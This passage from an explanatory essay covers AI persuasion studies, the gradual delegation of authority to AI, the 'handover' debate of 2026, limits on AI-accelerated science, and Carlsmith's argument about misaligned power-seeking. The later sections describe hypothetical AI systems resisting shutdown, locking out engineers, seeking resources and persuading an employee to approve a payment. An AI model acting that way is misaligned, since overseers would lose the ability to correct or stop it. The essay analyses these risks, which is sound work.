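The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

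So the experiments don't show that AI understands people better than a good debater does. The AI's lead might shrink in a spoken conversation, where it could not deliver 294 words in a second. People in the experiments also couldn't paste in text, or type while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed them more than ordinary messaging would.

An earlier study by many of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), looked at how developers can make models more persuasive. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Model size and tailoring messages to the individual had smaller effects. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models less accurate.

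Persuasive power therefore depends on more than general capability. A developer that trains a modest model to persuade may get a better persuader than one that builds a larger model for other purposes.

### Whether persuasion lasts and spreads

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered about policy issues, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. A single conversation can sway a decision that someone makes the same day, but it has much less effect on opinions months later. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

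Participants were also paid. Suppose a campaign persuades 2% of voters to spend 14 minutes talking with its AI, and the conversation moves each of them by 13 points. The average shift across all voters would be 0.26 points. An advertisement that reached every voter and moved each by half a point would have nearly twice the effect.

This limit is weaker for chatbots that people already consult. Hundreds of millions of people use them each week, some to ask about politics, so their developers don't have to attract an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labeling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive.

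The effects of rival persuaders could cancel out. The experiments presented only one side in each conversation, but a voter in a real election hears from several parties, and each could use an equally good AI. Even then, the companies that supply the models could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

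Competing efforts to persuade can cancel out only if an opponent knows there is a contest. An AI trying to get one employee to approve a payment may face no rival in that conversation. It also needs to persuade the employee only once, and the effect needs to last only until the payment is approved.

### How authority passes without a struggle

Patel argued that power rests mostly on authority and trust. People can give an AI authority because it has earned their trust, without anyone intending to give up control.

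Suppose an insurer uses an AI to recommend whether to pay claims, and an employee checks each recommendation. A check costs £5 and catches every mistake, and an uncaught mistake costs £400 on average.

1. The system performs well. At first it is wrong about one claim in 20, so checking prevents £20 of losses per claim and is clearly worth £5.
2. People stop checking. Once the system is wrong about only one claim in 200, checking prevents £2 of losses and still costs £5. The insurer saves money by paying claims without a check.
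3. Competitors follow. An insurer that keeps its checkers has higher costs, so it must charge more or accept less profit.
4. Taking the decision back becomes expensive. The experienced staff have left, new ones would need training, and customers expect an answer in seconds.

Each choice is sensible on the figures available, but the calculation treats mistakes as independent and ordinary. If an update makes the system wrong about a whole class of claims, or if the system has learned to favour some other result, an insurer that no longer checks may take a long time to notice. The insurer could guard against this by checking a random sample. Checking one claim in 50 would cost ten pence per claim and would reveal a large change, though it could easily miss a rare and deliberate one.

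Dean Ball's November 2026 essay *The Silent Consensus* applies the third step to whole companies. Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, but the essay gives his own views and not necessarily his employer's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture better than human competitors who also use AI. If people only slow the business down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive "to take their hands off the wheel".

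No company is close to this today, and even at OpenAI people still make most of the decisions. But a company could delegate claims handling or purchasing to AI long before it could delegate everything.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that even incremental progress in AI could cause an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI is hostile to people. Their argument rests on the idea that these societal systems serve people partly because they need people to run them.

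Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. If AI does the work, people lose income and the ability to strike, and a growing share of spending may go to what automated businesses need, such as chips and electricity.

Culture depends on people to create ideas and pass them on. If AI systems write most of what people read and provide much of their companionship, ideas could spread because they hold attention or suit the systems, even if those ideas don't benefit people.

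A state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even a selfish government reasons to keep them healthy and fairly content. A government that raised its revenue from automated companies and used AI to administer and enforce its laws would have fewer such reasons. People who lost influence in one area would also find it harder to keep it in others, because those with economic power can buy political influence and shape public opinion.

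*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That is a large assumption, because people who lose their jobs still have votes at first and can demand taxes on automated companies, limits on automation or a share of the profits. A gradual process also gives them time to notice that they are losing influence. But a country that restricts automation may fall behind one that doesn't, and voters may notice only after they have lost their main source of leverage.

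In the lecture on which he based his essay, Ball objected that someone who expected AI to displace people, if told five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) also reports that he admitted he could be wrong, particularly if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors. Slow displacement so far is good evidence against the fastest forecasts, but weaker evidence about what happens once systems can do whole jobs, since employers still need people for the parts that AI does badly.

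### Owners and the systems they own

Even a fully automated company has shareholders. The law lets them receive its profits, sell its assets and replace the AI that runs it, while the AI can't own property or hold office. If an AI decides a million insurance claims a year and the insurer can switch to another supplier next month, most of the power belongs to the insurer.

A disagreement between an AI and its owners would show how much power the AI has. Its authority is only delegated if the owners can notice what it is doing, overrule it and withstand the consequences. If they can't tell what it is doing, or if stopping it would ruin them, the AI has some power of its own, regardless of the law. The gradual argument therefore involves two shifts that may not happen together: one from workers and voters to owners, and another from owners to AI systems.

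The first shift could be dangerous on its own. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders have to convince these people that the work is at least acceptable, and an AI workforce would remove that check.

Hadshar describes three ways a small group could then take control, each of which would make the others easier. It could seize an institution, for example with military AI systems that obey one official instead of the law, or that are loyal to someone who secretly trained them to be. It could become so rich that governments depend on it for revenue. Or it could control the AI advisers and news systems through which everyone else learns what is happening.

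In the extreme case, a company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it has 1% of world output and grows by 50% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would produce half of world output after about 12 years and 99% after about 24. No company has even 1% today, and the calculation assumes that the company keeps its lead throughout. The best models now lead downloadable ones at hacking by only a few months. A feedback loop in AI research might widen such gaps, but the company would still have to hold off rivals and governments for years.

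Hadshar acknowledges other obstacles. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, powerful people have good reason to stop their rivals, and competition could spread capable models widely. But a group could succeed without the best model if it controlled the systems that an army or government already relied on.

A small group that uses AI to take control also needs its systems to obey it. Solving misalignment would prevent an AI from taking power against its owners' wishes, but it would also give those owners a more reliable workforce.

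### The handover debate of late 2026

In November 2026, leading AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should ever let AI direct society. Ball had said there was a silent consensus in the industry that people would lose control, which insiders accepted because they thought it inevitable rather than good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) calls the view that people should entrust their future to AI "handoverism" and reports encountering it often in San Francisco.

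The writer Scott Alexander defended a version of this. In the passage that Teslo quotes, he writes that if people had determined a godlike AI to be fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". The argument is that if the AI had better judgment and good aims, human control would only make its decisions worse. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have consented.

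Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected handing control to AI early in the month. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* quotes his post on X, in which he wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he told the New York Times in an interview on 18 November that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considered such a handover a "terrible idea". He warned that control could also pass to AI by accident.

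The news site Axios then reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives elsewhere were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the suggestion that he believed in surrendering free will to AI absurd. *Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, reproduces much of his reply. Amodei argues that supporters of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, and that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-government in exchange. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

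Amodei distinguishes this from letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug, which he often favours. But Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, and Amodei thinks it may make sense to slow some uses of AI that threaten jobs.

His distinction is clear for a single car, but the insurer's example shows how a series of ordinary delegations could add up to a loss of control that nobody chose. Preventing that would require a limit on how much is delegated in total, and someone would have to decide where to set it.

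Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* raises a different objection, that no public voted to build a technology meant to replace its labour. It notes that Amodei described joint oversight by democratic governments as "the work of years", although he has written that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027. If both estimates are right, the technology will come before the democratic control he wants.

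The newsletter also cites an internal slide by Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan that includes the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is several years old, and the phrase appears in brackets inside a question, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic plans now.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, Brockman and the company call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Even with perfect alignment, they argue, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. The standards would be shared, to keep cautious companies from losing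 out to careless ones.

Shared standards address the competitive pressure in the insurer's third step, which no company can remove alone. But limiting what AI systems can do doesn't limit how much authority people give them. An insurer may stop checking a system that is no smarter than its staff, simply because the system is cheaper. OpenAI would also need a reliable way to compare AI with people, and existing measures are weakest for judgment and work that is hard to check.

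thezvi doubts that any company has a workable alternative to handover. He argues that the proposals he has seen are either unstable or worse, and that the only plan without these faults is not to build superintelligent AI at all. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon makes a related point about incentives. He finds it "easy to be against handoff in principle", but observes that organisations which commit themselves to AI have tended to succeed, and so end up giving more of themselves over to it whatever their original goal.

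## Power through science and technology, and what limits it

New technology can create power that nobody had before, whereas breaking into computers or winning people's trust gives an AI a share of power that already exists. So many people expect discovery to be the largest source of power in the long run. In 1930, nobody could have obtained an atomic bomb through any amount of money or persuasion. Fifteen years later, the only country with the bomb could destroy a city with a single aircraft. Bostrom includes technology research among his six superpowers, and Yudkowsky's account of how humans came to dominate other animals is mostly about tools.

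The bomb also shows how much work lies between an idea and its use. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible. The United States tested one in July 1945. Most of the money spent on the bomb went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Better physicists might have shortened the calculations, but the plants would still have taken years to build.

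### From an idea to a working technology

A discovery usually goes through five steps before it changes much outside the laboratory. Better thinking helps with all of them, but each also includes some waiting or physical work.

| Step | What thinking can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Reading, calculating, deciding where to look | Collecting data that nobody has yet |
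| Experiment | Designing the test, analysing the results | Growing cells, running equipment |
| Trial | Choosing the conditions, spotting problems early | Waiting to see how patients or prototypes do |
| Manufacture | Designing the product and the factory | Building plants, obtaining materials |
| Adoption | Planning, explaining, adapting the product | Approval, training, replacing old equipment |

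AI can bring very large gains in the intellectual part of scientific work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw files on chemical samples and a two-sentence prompt. It returned finished analyses in 23 and 19 minutes, and put the purity of one compound at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. But someone first had to make the compound and run it through the instruments.

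Anthropic also acknowledges that most discoveries made with AI so far have come in fields where checking is fairly quick. Mathematics is the extreme case, since nobody has to build anything to check a result. Biology and medicine are a better test of whether AI can turn ideas into new abilities in the physical world.

### The enzymes in jumbo phages

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists had asked Claude for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read a molecule of RNA and make matching DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents went through more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases in 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on the 20 they found most promising. The agents processed about 210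 million tokens, or roughly 1,000 per enzyme, so they must have done much of the filtering with software they wrote themselves.

One Claude agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the gene for one of these enzymes, as well as a second protein beside it. The enzyme was already known. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic named the system ART. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments. These showed that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNA molecules.

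Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. By his account in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers them. His group says it identified the repeats and the second protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, partly by analysing the same 2022 experiment that Claude's agents later retrieved. The group had not published any of this, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with Claude while using it for his work. He suspects that Anthropic used the drafts to train later models.

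Anthropic denies this. It says it did not train Claude on any users' conversations, that its biologists can't read them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre acknowledges that "coincidences happen", because people in the field do similar things. Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts, so outsiders can't trace how the agents reached their result.

Claude was not the first to make this discovery. If its training data included Mestre's drafts, the search is weak evidence that Claude can make discoveries. If not, the search is still evidence of capability, because the agents found in less than a day, without access to the answer, something that specialists had thought worth years of study.

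The finding is also far from being a technology. Nobody knows what ART does. The geneticist Aaron Engelhart told CNN that the results are very interesting but don't demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Even so, shares in gene-editing companies fell after the announcement.

The history of CRISPR suggests how long the remaining steps can take. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) notes that CRISPR, too, began as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. Japanese researchers reported that repeat in 1987. In 2012, scientists showed how to use the system to cut chosen DNA sequences, and in 2023 regulators first approved a medicine based on it. Much of the first 25 years was lost because few people were looking, and agents could greatly shorten that kind of delay. Experiments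 and trials took up most of the next 11 years.

### One drug from 2019 to 2030

Rentosertib, a drug candidate from Insilico Medicine, has gone further along this path than most products of AI. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The company's software picked out the protein TNIK as a promising target, and a second program designed a molecule to block it. Both programs are specialised systems, not general models like Claude.

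| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies TNIK as a target |
| About mid-2021 | It chooses a molecule to develop |
| 2024 | *Nature Biotechnology* publishes the discovery and a safety trial in 78 healthy people |
| June 2025 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the first results in patients |
| September 2026 | The first patient in the final trial receives a dose |
| November 2028 | Planned enrolment of the last patient |
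| December 2029 | Expected first results |
| September 2030 | Hoped-for approval |

The company's paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* puts the time from target to chosen molecule at roughly 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* compares this with the usual three to five years. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, warns that the 18 months and the reported cost of about $150,000 are the industry's own figures.

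Even at face value, the saving is a modest share of the path from target to hoped-for approval, which takes 10 years and 9 months. With a conventional start it would have taken between 12 and 14 years, so AI shortened it by 12% to 25%. If software had produced the molecule instantly, approval would come only another 18 months earlier. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that after the first stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

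Insilico Medicine (2026) reports the latest results, from a trial in China that randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest single daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The difference of about 119 millilitres is encouraging because doctors consider a change of around 80 large enough to matter to a patient. But each group had only about 18 people, and the trial was designed mainly to check safety. Many earlier treatments for this disease also looked promising and then failed.

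The final trial is meant to test whether the effect is real. It will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks and mainly measure how fast they lose lung capacity, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Recruitment accounts for more of the long wait than treatment does, because people with this disease are hard to find. The 47 hospitals have 26 months to enrol the patients, which works out to only about one patient per hospital every four months.

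### Novices in a laboratory

An AI without a body could still affect laboratory work by advising the people who do it. This worries experts on biological weapons, because leading models answer difficult questions about laboratory methods better than many specialists do.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use. The main outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a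 virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is not significant, and AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

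Other results slightly favour the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they planned only after seeing the data, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

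The AI models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models may well make these mistakes less often. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Someone who has to keep a dish of cells free of contamination may learn more from watching another person do it than from reading even accurate instructions.

The trial ran from June to August 2025. Participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. By December 2026 all these models were more than a year old, and METR's time horizon had grown several-fold since GPT-5. The result is a poor guide to what beginners could do with today's models, but it does show that a model can score high on written biology tests and still give beginners little or no help in the lab.

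### Amodei's list of limits

Dario Amodei set out what else progress needs besides intelligence in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows the economist's idea of a marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of something, and asks how much extra intelligence adds when other things are in short supply. He names five:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells divide and animals grow at their own pace. Rentosertib's last patient will need 52 weeks of treatment whatever anyone knows about lungs.
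- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but few measurements that could tell them which is right.
- **Inherent complexity.** Some systems are so hard to predict that a far better mind could see only a little further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, regulators and people's habits slow the use of things that already work.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

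Amodei thinks intelligence can get around many of these limits over time, but not physical laws. He expected powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

A tenfold speed-up looks impossible for a single drug like rentosertib, because a tenth of its development time would be 13 months, leaving about a month for everything besides the year of treatment. But Amodei's forecast is about the whole field. If ten times as many good drugs entered trials each year, and each still took eight years, ten times as many would come out each year after the initial wait, provided there were enough patients, hospitals and money for all the trials. Insilico has named 31 molecules for development, and regulators have cleared 13 of them for trials in people. Only rentosertib has reached the final stage, partly because most of the others are newer.

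### Forecasts that fail after a few weeks

Chaotic systems set the clearest limit on what intelligence can do with imperfect measurements. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. If the error in a forecast doubles every *d* days, starts at *e* and makes the forecast useless once it reaches *E*, the forecast is useful for:

*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

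Suppose that the error doubles every two days and that today's starting error is a hundredth of the useless level.

| Starting error, as a share of the useless level | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 13 days |
| 1/1,000 | 20 days |
| 1/10,000 | 27 days |
| 1/100,000 | 33 days |

Extending a forecast by each additional week or so requires measurements ten times as accurate. Making the measurements a thousand times as accurate less than triples the length of the forecast. A cleverer forecaster can make better use of the measurements, but can't recover details that nobody measured.

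The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow faster than errors in large ones. If so, each halving of the measurement error extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added two days, the second one day, and each later one half as much as the one before it, no improvement in measurement could add more than four days.

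However, many useful things are not chaotic on the timescale that matters. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, and a drug molecule either fits its target or doesn't. Controlling something also often doesn't require predicting it far ahead. A pilot can't know what the turbulence will be in ten minutes, but can land safely by reacting to each gust. Similarly, an agent that can take new measurements every day only needs good forecasts one day ahead.

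### Weak links in production

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that weak links restrain growth. A weak link is a bottleneck that a surplus elsewhere can't make up for. For example, designing more molecules on a computer is a poor substitute for testing them in patients.

Suppose new medicines require design and testing. Let *A* be the amount of design work and *B* the amount of testing, both 1 at the start. A simple formula for poor substitutes is:

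output = 2 / (1/*A* + 1/*B*)

Output starts at 1. If AI does ten times as much design while testing stays the same, output rises to 1.82. With a thousand times as much design, output rises to 1.998, and it can never exceed 2. If design and testing were perfect substitutes, so that output was the average of *A* and *B*, the same thousandfold increase would raise output about 500-fold.

The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, but here it applies to the output of a whole industry, where tasks need not be done in sequence. It also shows how growth could surge and then fade, so someone who saw only the surge might expect explosive growth. If design doubles every year and testing grows by 2% a year, output grows by 35% in the first year, about 5% in the fifth and 2.1% in the tenth.

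People can respond by moving to the weak link. If half of an industry's staff did design and AI takes over all of it, the designers can retrain as testers and double the amount of testing, which raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. After that, further growth depends on making the tests themselves faster, cheaper or less necessary. The disagreement over weak links is therefore mostly about whether some essential task will stay slow for decades, or whether AI will speed up each of them in turn.

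### Fewer tests, quicker tests and robots

Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, even if each one takes as long as before. Suppose ten of the 1,000 molecules in a collection work. A chemist who tests the collection in random order will need 91 tests, on average, to find one that works. If a model picks a shortlist of 50 that includes eight of the ten, the average falls to fewer than six. Insilico says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project.

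Simulation can sometimes replace a test. It works well where people know the rules and have plenty of data, as with protein structures. No one can yet simulate a patient's lungs well enough to replace a trial, and building one such simulation would take measurements from many real patients.

A more realistic aim is to find early measurements that predict later results. If a blood test after 12 weeks reliably predicted lung function after a year, a trial could be 40 weeks shorter. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) describes blood proteins from 42 patients in the 12-week trial. Analysis by six different methods suggested younger bodies. But before regulators could rely on such a test, researchers would have to show that it predicts how patients fare, which would itself require some long trials.

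Running work in parallel also saves time. With twice as many hospitals enrolling at the same rate, rentosertib's trial could recruit its patients in 13 months instead of 26. In the laboratory, one machine can run many tests at once. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude models designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets, and that laboratory tests confirmed binding for 14 of them. SelectScience's *Carterra enables Anthropic's autonomous AI Protein Design Study*, which promotes the measuring equipment, describes unattended runs that compared many designs under identical conditions. Claude's best design for one target bound about 12 times as tightly as the winner of an earlier open competition. But a tightly binding protein is only a starting point for a drug, because it may be toxic or break down in the body.

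Robots could close the gap between design and testing. Adaptyv Bio, which sells laboratory testing, describes a loop in which a general model plans the work, specialised programs design thousands of molecules, an automated laboratory measures them, and the model learns from the results. A robot running day and night works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a technician. For now, Anthropic's biology experiments depend on people, though Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment. Insilico already has robotic laboratories, but its final trial is still an ordinary trial with patients, hospitals and a placebo.

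### Getting there first

Limits that apply to everyone don't prevent one side from gaining power over another. On 5 June 1944, as the Allies waited to invade Normandy, their meteorologists predicted a short break in the storms for the following day. German forecasters missed it, and Field Marshal Rommel had gone home to Germany. Neither side could have predicted the weather a month ahead, but the Allies needed only a better forecast for one day.

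Their advantage came largely from data, since they had weather stations and ships in the Atlantic and the Germans had few. An AI that reasons better than its opponents from the same measurements might gain less. But a slight lead in one decisive technology could be enough, even if the AI's foresight were imperfect and the economy still had weak links.

Someone who wants to do harm can also skip some of the steps that slow drug development. A weapon doesn't need regulatory approval or consenting patients, and its maker may accept a failure rate that no hospital would. The maker still has to carry out the physical steps, as the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial found.

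The size of the lead that better thinking brings depends on how long those physical steps take. Suppose one laboratory's AI finishes a design in one month while a rival's takes six. If both then need five years to test and build it, the first laboratory finishes five months ahead. In software, where a test may take a day, the same five months would allow about 150 further rounds of improvement before the rival started testing. A lead in AI is therefore likely to bring power over computer systems well before it brings new machines or weapons. Factories and large trials are also hard to hide, so rivals and governments would have some warning of a new physical technology.

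## Why growing power makes misalignment a concern

A lead in AI does harm only if whoever has it uses it badly. An agent with access to thousands of computers might use them only as its users asked. For misalignment to cause serious harm, a capable system must also have an aim that nobody intended and a chance to act on it before people stop it, and rising benchmark scores don't show that either condition holds.

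The harm from a misaligned AI may stay local. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns. A flaw in its objectives makes it send power only to town A during certain storms. Town B may suffer badly, but engineers who notice can take over the controls, because the system doesn't try to keep them. The problem would be much harder to fix if the system locked the engineers out, or broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better. Nuclear contamination is also hard to clean up, but such a system would be actively trying to keep or extend its control. Carlsmith calls this misaligned power-seeking, and considers it the most likely way for unintended AI behaviour to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of what humanity's future could be worth.

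### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It gives a probability for each premise of the argument, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. It concerns AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
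- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people, for example if they tried to turn it off.

AlphaGo plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it chooses its words to promote some objective.

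| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
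| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith can multiply his estimates because each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Someone who expects alignment to be easy should therefore give premise 3 a lower probability, but estimate premise 4 as if alignment had turned out to be hard, because lowering both for the same reason would count that expectation twice.

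Carlsmith thinks premise 2 could be false, because collections of specialised programs might do most valuable work without any of them planning strategically. On premise 3, he expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot with that. He also expects that smaller failures will give people warning before any causes $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. A disaster of that size would still be very far from the end of human control.

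The result is the product of the estimates, so it changes in proportion to each one. If premise 3 had a probability of 80%, the result would be 10.3%, and at 20% it would be 2.6%. A reader who thinks people would nearly always contain a rogue system might put premise 5 at 4%, which gives a result of 0.5%.

Recent progress bears most directly on the first two premises. Companies already sell agents that plan, and leading models can out-argue expert debaters in text and take over a hardened test network. If we treat premises 1 and 2 as certain and keep the other estimates unchanged, the overall probability is 9.9%. Even if everyone agreed about capability, the remaining gap to certainty, about 90 percentage points, would depend on how AI systems behave and how people respond.

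Carlsmith revised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He doesn't put much weight on any exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also notes that he talks about the subject mostly with people who already worry about it. But a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

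### Why different goals call for the same means

Carlsmith's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. Carlsmith lists five of Bostrom's examples, which we can apply to an imaginary agent whose only goal is to keep a shop's shelves full:

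- Self-preservation: an agent that someone has switched off can't order stock.
- Keeping its goal: if someone gave it a different goal, it would stop filling the shelves.
- Better thinking: more accurate forecasts mean fewer empty shelves.
- Better technology: so do faster deliveries.
- More resources: money buys stock.

An agent can have these reasons without fearing death or loving money, but other reasons can outweigh them. Resisting the shop's owner could get the agent replaced, and filling the shelves in the ordinary way may be much easier than acquiring a fortune first.

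Carlsmith limits the claim to systems that already plan in pursuit of a flawed objective. Power would also be useful to a system with good objectives, but those objectives could rule out unacceptable ways of getting it.

He gives a simple example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them. Neither team earned anything for touching the objects, yet both learned to take control of them. It is unclear how much planning this involved, since AI players can also find useful resources by trial and error.

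### Power as average achievable value

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define an agent's power in a situation *s* as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

- *R*(*s*) is the reward that a particular goal gives for being in situation *s*.
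- *V*(*s*) is the most total reward an agent with that goal could collect from *s* onwards, if a reward one step later counts for *γ* times as much. The number *γ* lies between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over goals.

Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent receives no matter what it does next. The fraction in front turns a total over an endless future into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, someone switches it off permanently. If it goes right, it stays on and can choose one of three lasting outcomes. Each possible goal assigns a random value between 0 and 1 to each of the four outcomes, including being switched off.

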